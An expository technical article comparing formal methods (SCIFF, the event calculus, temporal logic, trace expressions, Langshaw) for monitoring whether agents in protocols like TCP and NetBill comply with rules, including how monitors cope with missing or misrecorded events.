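The best-documented use of SCIFF on real data concerns mobile phones. When phones began to use TCP over radio networks, each manufacturer supplied its own implementation. A telecommunications provider had trouble with a server, and its experts suspected that some phones were opening connections too aggressively. Chesani and colleagues wrote the opening phase of TCP as SCIFF rules and used SOCS-SI to check the provider's connection logs.

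A TCP connection opens with three messages. The phone sends a `syn` with a sequence number, the server acknowledges it and sends a `syn` of its own, and the phone acknowledges that. Two forward rules describe this exchange. If the server is slow to reply, the TCP standard allows the phone to repeat its `syn`, but does not specify how long it must wait first. The provider's experts therefore asked for a third rule, shown here in shortened form:

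```
H(syn(Phone, Server, Number), T1) ∧ ta(TA)
→ EN(syn(Phone, Server, Number), T2) ∧ T2 < T1 ∧ T2 > T1 − TA
```

The knowledge base sets `TA` to 1,000 milliseconds. If a phone sends a `syn` at 5,000 and repeats it at 5,400, the second message triggers a ban on any identical message between 4,400 and 5,400. The first message falls within that period, so the phone has broken the rule.

In the logs, as the experts had suspected, different phones waited for different times before repeating the message, and some repeated it so quickly that they overloaded a busy server. The check identified these phones and helped the provider set a minimum waiting time, which became part of the quality-of-service requirements for its core network.

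The phones violated a rule that the experts had added because they already suspected the cause. They did not violate the TCP standard, which sets no minimum. SCIFF proved the suspicion from the records and showed which phones were responsible. Chesani does not report how many connections the logs contained or how long the check took.

The team ran the check afterwards, on a log file. They could also have checked the third rule live, because the violation is detectable as soon as the repeated `syn` arrives. The first two rules set no deadline for a reply, so a live check could not have flagged a missing one.

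### Other applications

The remaining applications are mostly demonstrations. One group concerns choreographies, which are shared rules for web services belonging to different organizations. In Chesani's example, a supplier must check its warehouse's stock before accepting an order, and must refuse customers from banned countries. In the eight-message test log, the supplier, devOnline, accepts an order from a criminal in the fictional country of Shackland. SCIFF reports a violation because the rules required a refusal.

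The printed rules don't quite produce that result by themselves. They create an expectation of a later refusal, with no deadline, and don't forbid an acceptance. SCIFF can flag the acceptance itself as a violation only if the designer closes the protocol.

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2010), in *On the integration of declarative choreographies and Commitment-based agent societies*, make such rules easier to write. A designer draws them in a graphical language called DecSerFlow, and the drawing is translated into SCIFF rules. Their example, again invented, involves a customer, a seller and a warehouse. The seller may confirm an order only if the warehouse has already confirmed the shipment, but may refuse the order without asking the warehouse. A flowchart would have to specify when the seller contacts the warehouse, which would rule out some acceptable ways of doing business.

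In medicine, Chesani and colleagues wrote a hospital guideline for patients with infections as about 20 integrity constraints. The guideline covers seven phases, from arrival in the emergency room to a health evaluation after treatment. One rule requires a physician to examine each patient within six hours of arrival. If a patient arrives at minute 10 and no examination appears in the record before minute 370, SOCS-SI reports a violation. Chesani says the team tested the guideline on a set of clinical trials, but gives no results and does not describe a hospital using the system.

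SOCS-SI has also monitored students learning to use a word processor. In a working prototype, filters for Microsoft Word and OpenOffice Writer sent each keystroke and menu choice to SOCS-SI, which compared them with the acceptable ways to complete a task, such as printing a file and then closing the program. This application suits SCIFF well because students can reach the same goal in several ways.

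Work on business processes has mainly concerned logs. The 2016 admissions model came from a real university, but the researchers modified it to make the test harder. They tested whether SCIFF could handle gaps in the logs, not whether the university had followed its procedure. Chesani, Mello and colleagues extended the approach in *Compliance in Business Processes with Incomplete Information and Time Constraints* to cover limits on how long activities take and how much time passes between them. Gavanelli and colleagues also list legal reasoning as an application.

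These projects show that SCIFF's language can describe rules from very different fields, but they provide much less evidence about continuous operation. Only the telecommunications case both used an outside organization's records and reported an effect on that organization's operations, and even there SCIFF analysed a log and did not supervise the live network.

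## How do commitments, event calculus and temporal logic check the same conversations?

Instead of expectations, other researchers have used commitments, the event calculus or temporal logic to write rules that an outside observer can check. All three can describe a purchase under NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods. Suppose Alice asks Bob, a merchant, for the price of a journal article, and he quotes 3 dollars. She orders the article, Bob sends an encrypted copy, and she pays. Bob then sends a receipt with the decryption key.

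### The purchase as expectations

Torroni and colleagues write NetBill as ten integrity constraints. Two of them, without the encryption, are:

```
H(tell(Customer, Merchant, payment(Item, Price), Id), T)
→ E(tell(Merchant, Customer, delivery(Item, Price), Id), T1) ∧ T1 < T

H(tell(netbill, Merchant, signedResult(Customer, Item, Price), Id), T)
→ E(tell(Merchant, Customer, receipt(Item, Price), Id), T1) ∧ T < T1
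```

If Alice pays, Bob should already have delivered the article at that price. If the NetBill server confirms the payment, Bob should then send the receipt.

The ten constraints also require a payment message from the customer before a merchant endorses a payment order, which Alberti's eight don't. In the longer version, a confirmed transfer requires an earlier endorsed order, which requires an earlier payment, which requires an earlier delivery. A merchant in a compliant history therefore can't collect the money without sending the goods first.

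The published rule for receipts has no deadline, so a monitor can't report a missing receipt until the history closes. A simpler version, with a deadline and without the server, makes a better test for the other approaches:

```
H(pay(Customer, Merchant, Item), T)
→ E(receipt(Merchant, Customer, Item), T1) ∧ T < T1 ∧ T1 ≤ T + 40
```

If Alice pays at time 5, Bob has until 45.

### The purchase as commitments

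A commitment is a promise by one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. `C(bob, alice, receipt)` means Bob owes Alice a receipt. The conditional commitment `CC(bob, alice, pay, receipt)` means he will owe her one if she pays.

In a commitment protocol, the designer specifies which commitments each message creates. Bob's quote creates two conditional commitments, to send the article if Alice agrees to pay for it and to send a receipt if she pays. Alice's order creates a conditional commitment for her to pay if Bob delivers. When a condition comes true, an unconditional commitment replaces the conditional one.

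| Message | Debt it creates | Debt it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Bob quotes a price | None, only conditional promises | None |
| Alice orders the article | Bob owes the article | None |
| Bob delivers it | Alice owes 3 dollars | Bob's debt of the article |
| Alice pays | Bob owes a receipt | Alice's debt of 3 dollars |
| Bob sends the receipt | None | Bob's debt of the receipt |

The order puts Bob in debt because his promise to deliver depended on Alice's promise to pay, which she makes by ordering.

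The monitor keeps a list of the commitments in force. Torroni and colleagues count an agent as compliant if it discharges its unconditional commitments, so Bob can't break the protocol just by quoting a price. Each commitment also has a named debtor, unlike an expectation.

Singh defined six operations on commitments in 1999. Two are creating a commitment and discharging it, which means bringing about what it promised. The other four change or end an existing commitment. If Bob owes Alice a receipt, he can cancel the commitment, usually by taking on another in compensation, such as a refund. He can also delegate it to a distributor, Dan, who then owes Alice the receipt. Alice can release Bob from the commitment, or assign it to her employer, so that Bob owes the employer the receipt.

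Commitments put few restrictions on the order of messages. Suppose Alice orders the article without asking the price. This violates the ten constraints, because an order requires an earlier quote. In the commitment version, she has promised to pay if Bob delivers the article and promises a receipt, and he can decide whether to go ahead. Torroni and colleagues note that a SCIFF designer can allow the same freedom by writing forward rules instead of backward ones. The two versions of NetBill therefore differ here because their designers chose different rules, and either language could express the other policy.

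The basic notation is seriously limited for monitoring because `C(bob, alice, receipt)` has no deadline, so Bob can never violate it while the purchase remains open.

### Commitments in the event calculus

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for working out what is true at each moment from the events so far. It calls a fact that can change over time a fluent. Events start and end fluents, according to rules such as this one:

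`holds_at(F, T) ← initiates(Event, F, T0) ∧ T0 < T ∧ ¬clipped(T0, F, T)`

In the event calculus, a fluent F holds at time T if some event started it at an earlier time T0 and no event has ended it since. Bob's commitment to send a receipt begins when Alice pays and lasts until he sends it, with no extra rule for the time in between. Pınar Yolum and Singh used the event calculus to define commitments this way.

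Standard versions of the calculus evaluate queries over a fixed record and start again from the beginning when a new event arrives. The Reactive Event Calculus (REC) stores the interval during which each fluent holds and changes only the intervals that a new event affects. Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2012) describe two implementations in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*. One consists of SCIFF rules. When Bob's debt begins, SCIFF generates an interval that starts at 5 and has an unknown end, and an expectation that a later event will end it. The receipt triggers an internal event that fulfils this expectation.

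The SCIFF version inherits SCIFF's guarantees of soundness and completeness, but it slows down on long records. The plain Prolog version adds and deletes stored intervals directly. It is much faster, but the commands that make these changes have no declarative meaning, so its formal properties are harder to prove.

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, add deadlines and data to commitments and monitor them with REC. In their notation, the rule about receipts becomes:

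```
create(pay(Customer, Merchant, Item),
       C(Merchant, Customer, property(e(T1, T2), receipt_sent(Item))), T)
← T1 = T + 1, T2 = T + 40

initiates(receipt(Merchant, Customer, Item), receipt_sent(Item), T)
```

The `e` means that the property must become true at some time in the interval. Alice's payment at 5 creates a commitment for the interval from 6 to 45, and a receipt at 25 satisfies it. If the commitment is still active when an event arrives after 45, the monitor marks it as violated. As in SCIFF, the monitor may need a clock event to detect the violation promptly.

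Chesani and colleagues distinguish a violated commitment from a cancelled one, because cancelling requires someone to act. Bob can cancel his debt before the deadline if the protocol allows it, but not afterwards. They also let the designer decide who may perform each operation on a commitment. In an open market, for example, only Bob should be able to put himself in debt. In a family, a father can create a commitment for his son by ordering him to do his homework, although the son can still disobey.

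### What REC adds to expectations

SCIFF can already list the expectations that are pending, fulfilled or violated, but a violated expectation makes its branch fail, so nothing more can be derived from it in that branch. REC's main addition is to make a violation a fact that other rules can use. Bragaglia and colleagues give the example of a seller who must send a receipt within ten time units of an order closing. If the seller misses the deadline, another rule requires a discounted receipt. A SCIFF designer could write the two receipts as alternatives, but then a seller who missed the deadline and sent the discounted one would count as fully compliant.

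In a car rental example from the 2012 commitments paper, a violation creates a new commitment to pay an amount that nobody could have known when the customer, John, signed the contract. His hired car breaks down on day 13, and the agency has until day 15 to replace it but does so on day 18. The contract promises 20 dollars for each day of delay, so the violation commits the agency to paying John 60 dollars, which it does on day 30.

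REC can also monitor a duty to keep something true, which is awkward to write as an expectation. Replacing `e(T1, T2)` with `u(T1, T2)` requires a property to hold throughout the interval. The rental agency is committed in this way to keeping the car working, and the breakdown violates that commitment immediately. A NetBill merchant could also promise to keep a quoted price for an hour.

In a live monitor, a later event should not change an answer that someone has already acted on. *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, by Chesani, Mello and colleagues, describes its answers as "provably sound and irrevocable". According to Bragaglia and colleagues, the SCIFF version guarantees this if events arrive in order and each fluent's start and end depend only on the present and past. Unknown values in a commitment can cause problems. If a husband promises his wife some unspecified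 food, then buys pizza at time 20 and chicken at time 30, a logically complete monitor reports at 20 that the pizza satisfied the promise. At 30 it adds that the chicken did too, but by then the wife may already have complained if she hates pizza.

The 2012 paper tested the Prolog version on 6,000 events from 200 rental customers, which took 277 seconds in total on a 2 GHz Core i7 laptop. The slowest event took 294 milliseconds. Making the contract up to 50 times longer had no significant effect, but increasing the agency's fleet from 200 cars to 20,000 raised the time for the slowest event to about 2.5 seconds. Each event also takes longer as the record grows, because the monitor never discards anything. Chesani and colleagues contrast the monitor with a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach. The monitor has an easier task because it follows only the run that occurs.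 In tests by El-Menshawy and co-authors, a model checker proved properties of NetBill in 1 second for 10 agents but needed about 18 minutes for 20, when the model had over 400 million states.

The same paper acknowledges that nobody had yet used commitments in concrete applications. It also lists limits of its own method: events must occur one at a time, and the language cannot easily express periodic duties, such as opening a gate every morning.

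### A faster event calculus, and language models that write its rules

The Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC) deals with growing records by keeping only a window of recent events in memory. According to Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, earlier tests found it faster than jREC, the packaged form of REC. Their NetBill specification has 15 rules, including this one:

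```
initiatedAt(obl(send_EPO(Customer, iServer, Goods)) = true, T)
← happensAt(start(contract(Merchant, Customer, Goods) = true), T)
```

When a contract between merchant and customer begins, the customer becomes obliged to send an electronic payment order to the server.

Few merchants or customers could write this, so Kouvaras and colleagues asked language models to translate plain descriptions into RTEC rules. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet on seven applications, five times each. On about 132,000 items of synthetic NetBill data, Claude's rules gave the same results as the handwritten ones. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes added the merchant to the obligation above. When they did, the monitor still calculated the correct intervals but had to consider every pairing of customer and merchant, which slowed it considerably.

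The handwritten NetBill rules were public, so the models may have seen them in training. A protocol for formal arguments is a better test because the researchers kept its handwritten rules private. GPT-5 scored perfectly there too. Claude sometimes turned an "or" in the description into an "and", so a concession took effect in far fewer cases than it should have. Such an error is dangerous in a monitor because the rules still run and look reasonable.

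### Temporal logic on finite records

Declare is a set of graphical business rules that grew out of DecSerFlow. Each drawing stands for a formula in linear temporal logic. The rule that a receipt must follow a payment is called "response":

`G(pay → F receipt)`

It has the same form as the rule that every request is eventually answered. On a finite record, the receipt must come before the record ends.

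A monitor can turn this formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, in this case two. It starts in "nothing owed", moves to "receipt owed" when a payment arrives, and moves back when a receipt arrives. The agents have complied if the automaton is in "nothing owed" when the record ends. A single receipt therefore settles any number of earlier payments, unless the monitor runs a separate copy for each purchase.

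Even with separate copies, the formula's `pay` is a bare proposition, which can't hold an item or a price. To require that Alice's order repeat the price Bob quoted, a designer would need a separate proposition for each possible price. The formula also can't measure the time between events. Bragaglia and colleagues get around both limits by translating the drawings into the event calculus. In their version, the receipt must come 20 to 40 time units after the payment. After a payment at time 5, the rule stays pending until a receipt at 25 fulfils it; a receipt at 55 would be too late.

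Automata are best at detecting conflicts between rules early. Suppose every payment must lead to a later receipt, every receipt must lead to a later entry in Bob's accounts, and no entry may follow the closing of the accounts. Bob closes his accounts, and then Alice pays. No continuation can satisfy all the rules after that, so an automaton that combines them reaches a dead end as soon as she pays. SCIFF would expect a receipt and forbid an entry, but the rule linking the two applies only after a receipt is sent, so SCIFF would report the conflict only when Bob sent one or the deadline for sending it passed.

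Early detection requires an automaton whose size, in the worst case, is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A designer can keep a separate automaton for each rule, but then conflicts between rules go undetected. Once the automaton exists, checking each message takes only one step. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) applies this to conversations that each participant records separately. The method builds a checker for each participant once and reuses it on every record, in time proportional to the record's length. The records conform if they can be interleaved into a single sequence that the protocol accepts.

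### Cranefield's expectations

Stephen Cranefield brought the idea of an expectation into temporal logic itself. In the version he developed with Michael Winikoff, a rule has a condition and an expected formula. When the condition becomes true, the formula becomes an active expectation, and the monitor rewrites it after each state to describe only what remains to be done. For example, this rule expects a receipt within three states of a payment, where X means "in the next state":

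`pay → X(receipt ∨ X(receipt ∨ X receipt))`

Each state without a receipt removes one layer of the formula. If a receipt arrives, the formula becomes true and the expectation is fulfilled. After three states without one, the formula becomes false and the expectation is violated.

An expectation in SCIFF concerns a single event, whereas Cranefield's can describe a whole pattern. For example, a quote could create the expectation that the merchant keeps the price at 3 dollars until the customer orders, written `price_3 U order`, where U means "until". A SCIFF designer would have to express the same duty by banning every message that changes the price. However, the receipt rule counts states instead of measuring time, so a burst of unrelated messages could use up Bob's three chances. Cranefield's earlier rule language avoided this problem by using time intervals.

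### Trace expressions

An automaton's formula describes one rule at a time. A trace expression describes the whole conversation, somewhat like a regular expression for messages. Davide Ancona, Angelo Ferrando and Viviana Mascardi began developing the notation about 15 years ago. The NetBill purchase could look like this:

`Purchase = request : quote : (ε ∨ (order : delivery : payment : receipt : ε))`

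A colon means that the message on its left comes before the rest, ∨ separates alternatives, and ε is the empty conversation. After each message, the monitor replaces the expression with what may still follow. Once the quote has been sent, only the part in brackets remains, and its ε allows Alice to leave without ordering. If she orders, the monitor is left with `delivery : payment : receipt : ε`. A payment before the delivery is then an immediate violation, because the protocol as written is closed and the expression allows only a delivery next.

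Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, list three further operators: one joins two conversations end to end, one requires a record to satisfy two expressions at once, and the shuffle operator `|` mixes two conversations in any order. Expressions can also refer to themselves, which lets them count. For example, the NetBill server should return one result for each endorsed order, however many orders are waiting:

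`Server = ε ∨ (endorsed : ((result : ε) | Server))`

Each endorsed order adds one result that must arrive later. A finite automaton can't check this rule for an unlimited number of orders, because it would need a different state for each number of outstanding results.

The operators have no variables and no clock. Each name in an expression stands for a set of messages, so `quote` can cover quotes at every price, but the expression can't relate the price in the order to the price in the quote. To express a deadline, the designer has to treat a timeout as another event. Checking usually takes little computation. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* reports that the amount needed in experiments was usually proportional to the length of the record.

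A monitor for a whole market can become a bottleneck, so Ancona and colleagues also worked on splitting an expression into separate ones for each agent. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives the buyer's part of a similar purchase. The buyer sends a request, receives an offer, and then either rejects the offer, or accepts it, receives the goods and pays. *RV4JaCa* (2022) connects such monitors to JaCaMo, a platform for building agents. It exchanges JSON messages with them, so developers can also use monitors based on other notations.

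### Agents that check themselves

All these monitors watch from outside. Stefania Costantini's agents check their own behaviour while they run. In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini argues that nobody can foresee every order in which events will reach an agent. She therefore adds temporal rules to the agent's program, which it tests at a frequency the designer chooses. If Bob were such an agent, he might have this rule after Alice's payment at time 5:

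`F(5,45) receipt_sent`

`receipt_sent` must become true at some point between times 5 and 45. Costantini's logic attaches explicit times to "eventually", "always" and "never" but doesn't allow one timed operator inside another, which keeps the checks simple.

A complete rule can also name the events that trigger the check, the events that make the check irrelevant, and a repair. Bob's rule might trigger the check after a payment, drop it if Alice cancels, and have Bob send the receipt at once if it is missing. A repair can even replace one of the agent's software components. To prevent a public violation, the designer would have to give Bob an earlier private deadline, such as 35, because a repair that starts after 45 is too late for Alice.

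An agent's own checks can use its beliefs and plans, which an outside monitor can't access. For example, Bob might notice before any deadline passes that his receipt printer has failed. But Alice can't verify that Bob runs the checks, and a dishonest Bob could remove them. Such checks are useful to an owner who wants a reliable agent, but strangers who deal with the agent still need evidence from outside it.

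### Protocol languages for shopping agents

AI shopping agents have made protocols like NetBill a commercial concern. Google leads work on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which standardizes how a customer's agent deals with a merchant's. Its specification consists of data formats, prose and examples, without a formal statement of which actions may follow which. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, rewrote its checkout process in Langshaw, a declarative protocol language. One line reads:

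`Business: Completed(cid, Complete, order)`

The merchant can report a completed checkout only after the customer's agent has performed the action `Complete`, because `Complete` appears in the brackets. The identifier `cid` links both actions to the same checkout.

Langshaw has few other constructs. "Sayso" specifies who has priority in setting each piece of information, while "nono" and "nogo" specify which actions conflict (Singh, Christie and Chopra, *Langshaw*, 2026). In the checkout protocol, only the merchant has sayso over the order details, and a nono prevents a checkout from both completing and failing. Each piece of information can have only one value per checkout, so if NetBill were written in Langshaw, Bob couldn't quote two prices in the same purchase. These constructs set no deadlines, so a Langshaw protocol on its own has no way to identify a late receipt.

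Developers normally use the protocol to guide an agent's actions rather than to check them afterwards. An adapter computes which actions are currently allowed, and the agent, which may be a language model, chooses among them. Christie and colleagues connected such agents to Google's sample merchant. But the adapter restricts only the agents that use it, so a customer who distrusts the merchant still needs a monitor.

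Writing the protocol formally exposed an assumption in UCP that the customer's agent waits for a reply before sending its next instruction. If it does not wait, the instruction to complete the checkout can arrive before an earlier change to the order, and the merchant may sell the customer the wrong things. The Langshaw version also has a gap. It counts a checkout as finished only if it completes or fails, but it does not allow a checkout to fail after the merchant has created it, so a checkout that the customer cancels at that stage can never finish.

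### Choosing an approach

| Approach | Data | Deadlines | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations in SCIFF | Variables and arithmetic | Limits on an expectation's time | A branch for each |
| Commitments in REC | Variables and arithmetic | An interval for each commitment | Several events can bring about one property |
| Temporal logic on finite records | A proposition for each value | Counting states, or a timed logic | "Or" in the formula |
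| Trace expressions | Sets of messages | Timeout events | A choice between conversations |
| Langshaw | Named values that can't change | None | Actions that exclude each other |

REC is fast partly because of how it handles alternatives. If either a receipt or a refund would satisfy Alice, the designer can define a property `settled` that either message makes true. REC then keeps one record, whereas a SCIFF rule with two alternatives creates two branches. The extra branches are worthwhile when the alternatives lead to different later duties, or when part of an expected message is still unknown. SCIFF also uses one language for monitoring and proving properties of the protocol in advance, an advantage that Torroni and colleagues emphasize.

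Commitments in REC are the most natural choice for a long contract in which one breach leads to penalties, refunds and new deadlines. An automaton suits a small, stable set of rules and a heavy flow of messages, especially if an operator wants to know as soon as compliance becomes impossible. Trace expressions are easiest to write when the protocol is mostly a fixed sequence of messages with a few choices, and hardest when agents may act in almost any order. The published timings come from different machines and records, so they can't be used to rank the approaches by speed.

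A designer can also combine these approaches. Chesani and colleagues translate both DecSerFlow drawings and commitments into SCIFF and use each for a different part of the same sale. The drawings constrain the order of messages, such as the rule that a customer can't commit an order after cancelling it. Commitments handle exceptions. If the seller refuses an order that the customer has already paid for, the seller owes a refund, and the drawings don't have to show every sequence of events that could lead there.

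## What happens when the monitor misses events or misreads them?

SCIFF's theorems guarantee a correct verdict about the history it receives. That verdict is also correct about what the agents did only if the history contains every event relevant to the rules, with all its details and the right time. Chesani and colleagues note that the usual notion of compliance assumes that the record is "a faithful footprint of reality".

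The table uses the phone protocol to show what goes wrong when the monitor misses or misreads events. In each row, Alice asks Bob for the number at time 10 in dialogue `d1`, so he must reply by time 19.

| What Bob did | Fault in the record | Verdict when the history closes |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the number at 12 | His reply is missing | Violation |
| Sent the number at 12 and refused at 15 | His refusal is missing | Compliant |
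| Never replied | Alice's question is missing | Compliant |
| Sent the number at 19 | The record gives the time as 21 | Violation |
| Sent the number at 12 in `d1` | The record gives the dialogue as `d2` | Violation |

All five verdicts are wrong about Bob, though SCIFF's reasoning is sound. SCIFF can't distinguish a silent agent from a faulty recorder using the history alone.

The effect of losing a message depends on the rule. If the monitor misses Alice's question, it expects nothing of Bob under query-ref. NetBill's rule about quotes requires an earlier price request, so if the recorder loses that request, the merchant seems to have sent an unrequested quote.

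A record that arrives late can lead the monitor to report a false violation, even if its timestamp is correct. Suppose Bob answers at 19, but his message reaches the monitor after one that Carol sent at 27. When SCIFF receives Carol's message, it concludes that the deadline has passed and reports a violation before Bob's answer arrives. A designer could hold messages back for a few time units and sort them by timestamp, but that would delay every verdict.

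### The shop's own log

Chesani's example of devOnline, the shop that sells to a customer from a banned country, shows how a log can be accurate and still lack what the rules need. The customer is called bankJob, and the shop's warehouse is devWare. The log contains only the messages that devOnline sent or received:

| Time | Message | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purchase order, giving the country | bankJob | devOnline |
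| 3 | Is the device in stock? | devOnline | devWare |
| 10 | Three in stock | devWare | devOnline |
| 12 | Order accepted | devOnline | bankJob |
| 13 | Shipment order | devOnline | devWare |
| 16 | Shipment confirmed | devWare | devOnline |
| 19 | Payment | bankJob | devOnline |
| 21 | Receipt | devOnline | bankJob |

The rules require a rejection but set no deadline for it, and they don't forbid the acceptance at 12. In an open protocol, devOnline could therefore send a rejection at 30, long after taking the money, and still comply. The violation becomes certain only when the history closes without a rejection.

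Closing the history also produces a false alarm. After the shipment order at 13, the warehouse is expected to ask the customer for delivery details, and the customer is expected to supply them. Those messages pass directly between devWare and bankJob, so they don't appear in the shop's log. A strict check of that log would report that the warehouse failed to ask, even if it had asked. The same eight messages would fail the check even if bankJob lived in a permitted country, and every other completed sale in the log would also fail.

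Closing the protocol would catch the acceptance but add another false alarm. SCIFF generates no expectation that the warehouse will confirm the shipment until the log shows that the customer sent the delivery details. That event is missing from the log, so the confirmation at 16 would count as unexpected.

Another weakness of the log is that devOnline, the shop under suspicion, keeps it. The only evidence of bankJob's country is devOnline's record of the order. If the shop changed the country to a permitted one, the rules would allow the acceptance.

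### Assuming the missing messages

SCIFF can handle the warehouse's messages by abduction. In the 2016 method of Chesani and colleagues, a designer marks each activity as always, never or possibly observable. If the rules require an activity that is never observable, SCIFF assumes it happened and writes the assumption as `ABD(event, time)`. For a possibly observable activity, SCIFF tries both a recorded event and an assumed one.

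A designer would mark the two messages between devWare and bankJob, the request and the details, as never observable. SCIFF must still find times for them that fit the rules. The request must come after the shipment order at 13 and before the details, and the details must come before the confirmation at 16. Times are whole numbers, so the only solution is a request at 14 and details at 15. If the warehouse had confirmed at 15, there would have been no room for both messages, and the sale would have failed the check.

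Both false alarms disappear, and the real violation remains. The shop's own messages are always observable, so SCIFF can't assume a rejection that isn't in the log. The 2016 method also treats its models as closed, so it would flag the acceptance too.

An honest sale with the same gaps would be "conditionally compliant", meaning it complies if the assumed events occurred. A log is strongly compliant if it complies without any assumptions, and non-compliant if no set of assumptions would make it comply.

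Chesani and colleagues illustrate the difference with the procedure for an Italian permit of stay. One log shows that a person arrived, obtained an identity certificate at an unknown time, and received the permit. This log is conditionally compliant, on the assumption that the person obtained the certificate after arriving and presented it before the permit was issued. Another log shows both an identity certificate and a check of application documents. These steps belong to alternative routes through the procedure, so no assumption can make the log compliant.

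The method can also fill in missing details, because it lets a recorded event contain variables. Suppose the monitor records that Bob sent Alice a message at 12, but not its content. The message could be the number or a refusal, and Bob complies either way. If the monitor then records a refusal from Bob at 15, he is still conditionally compliant, but only on the assumption that the message at 12 was also a refusal, since giving the number would have barred him from refusing later.

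The result depends heavily on what the designer declares to be observable. In tests on Frankfurt University's admissions procedure, a log with a single event passed when the testers declared nothing, and SCIFF found 16 ways to complete it with up to 32 events. When they declared about half the activities to be always or never observable, a log with a single event failed. A careless declaration can make the check too lenient. For example, if Bob's replies are declared only "possibly observable", his silence is conditionally compliant, because he may have sent a reply that the recorder missed.

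### Working out what must have happened

This kind of abduction tries to complete the record in a way that complies with the rules. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) instead fill the gaps with any actions that were possible, including forbidden ones, so a reconstructed action can prove a violation.

In their example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The monitor knows that robot 1 starts in office a and robot 3 in office e. In the first step, it sees robot 1 move from a to b and doesn't see the other two robots move. In the second step, it sees robot 3 move from a to b.

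If robot 3 left office a in the second step, it must have entered a in the first, when robot 1 was still there. By inferring this move, the monitor identifies a violation that it would miss if it used only the moves the cameras recorded. Sometimes several actions fit the evidence and every one of them would break a rule. Criado and Such call such a violation "discovered", because the monitor can establish that the robot broke a rule but not which action it took.

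The simulations covered buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected. The reconstruction in these simulations is approximate because the full search takes exponential time.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | Reconstruction: identified | Reconstruction: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
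| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 60% of the corridors, reconstruction raised the share of detected violations from 55% to 81%. It helped less when agents had more options. In a second set of simulations, with randomly generated actions and rules, it raised detection from 53% to 98% when there were two kinds of action, but only from 31% to 39% when there were 128.

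This makes the method less promising for conversations. If a robot leaves an office, the monitor can infer that it had entered, but Bob's later messages may not reveal that he once refused. Reconstruction works best when a hidden act has visible consequences. Criado and Such give the example of a black-market sale, where the authorities can't observe the sale but may detect the money being laundered.

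### Changing the rule to suit the monitor

A designer can also weaken the rule until the monitor can check it reliably. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on a situation. If two sequences of events give the same test results throughout, but only one breaks the rule, the monitor must return "undefined". This differs from the "inconclusive" verdict on an unfinished record, because waiting for more events may never help.

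In their example, cars on a ring road may travel at 60 mph at most, and the possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can't distinguish 60 from 70, and its verdict on both is undefined. The best rule for this camera therefore forbids only 80. (The paper's printed formula would require 80 instead, but its definition gives the rule described here.) Under this rule, drivers at 70 aren't caught, but drivers who keep to the 60 mph limit are never accused.

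The general method adjusts each part of a rule in the agent's favour. For an obligation, fewer situations trigger the duty, more kinds of behaviour satisfy it, and fewer situations count as the deadline. For a prohibition, fewer situations trigger the ban, fewer kinds of behaviour break it, and more situations end it. Alechina and colleagues prove that the adjusted rule is optimal, meaning that any other rule the same monitor can check without ever accusing an innocent agent misses at least as many violations. Computing the adjusted rule can take time exponential in the size of the original rules, but a designer can compute it before the agents start.

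The same idea helps with inaccurate clocks. Suppose the recorder may stamp Bob's message with a time up to two units too late. A reply sent at 19, his last permitted time, could be stamped 21. If the monitor accepts recorded times up to 21, it never penalizes a punctual reply, although it will miss some late ones.

Weakening the rule is reasonable when a violation leads to a penalty and a false accusation would be unjust. Someone who wants early warning of a dangerous act might instead tighten the rule and accept more false alarms. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which rules are actually enforced to decide rationally whether to comply. For example, a driver who knows how the camera works can do 70 without being penalized.

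### Putting odds on a gap

Sometimes the monitor knows that an event occurred but not which one. In *Mind the Gap!*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi handle such gaps by adding probabilities to trace expressions, the notation that describes a whole conversation and what may still follow. The probabilities can come from a statistical model of the system, which a designer can train on complete records.

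In one example, a planetary rover dispatches commands to its instruments. A dispatched command has a 7% chance of getting lost, in which case the next event is a new command. Otherwise, the instrument reports success 97% of the time and failure 3% of the time. If the monitor sees a command, then a dispatch, then a gap, the missing event was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.9021, a failure with probability 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.0279, or a new command with probability 0.07.

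The monitor keeps all three possibilities open. If the next event is a dispatch, the missing event must have been a new command, since a dispatch can't directly follow a success or a failure. The least likely event may therefore be the only one that fits, and the monitor can identify it only if it hasn't already discarded that possibility.

Keeping every possibility takes a lot of computation. In the rover example, "command" covers 16 events, because it combines two instruments, two instructions and four possible times. If the protocol offers two ways to continue after a command, a single gap creates 32 possibilities, and the next gap multiplies them again. Ancona and colleagues had tested the method only in simulation when they published it.

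The method also requires the monitor to detect each gap. If Bob's refusal is lost without any sign that he sent a message, the monitor has no gap to fill.

### Several observers

A second observer may have seen what the first one missed. For the devOnline sale, devWare's log would contain the request for delivery details, so combining the two logs would remove the false alarm without any assumptions.

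Combining logs can create false violations, because SCIFF counts the same message recorded at two different times as two events. Suppose two observers record one `syn` message from a phone, with clocks that differ by four milliseconds. The combined history would then violate the telecom provider's rule against quick repeats. Someone has to match the duplicates before the check begins.

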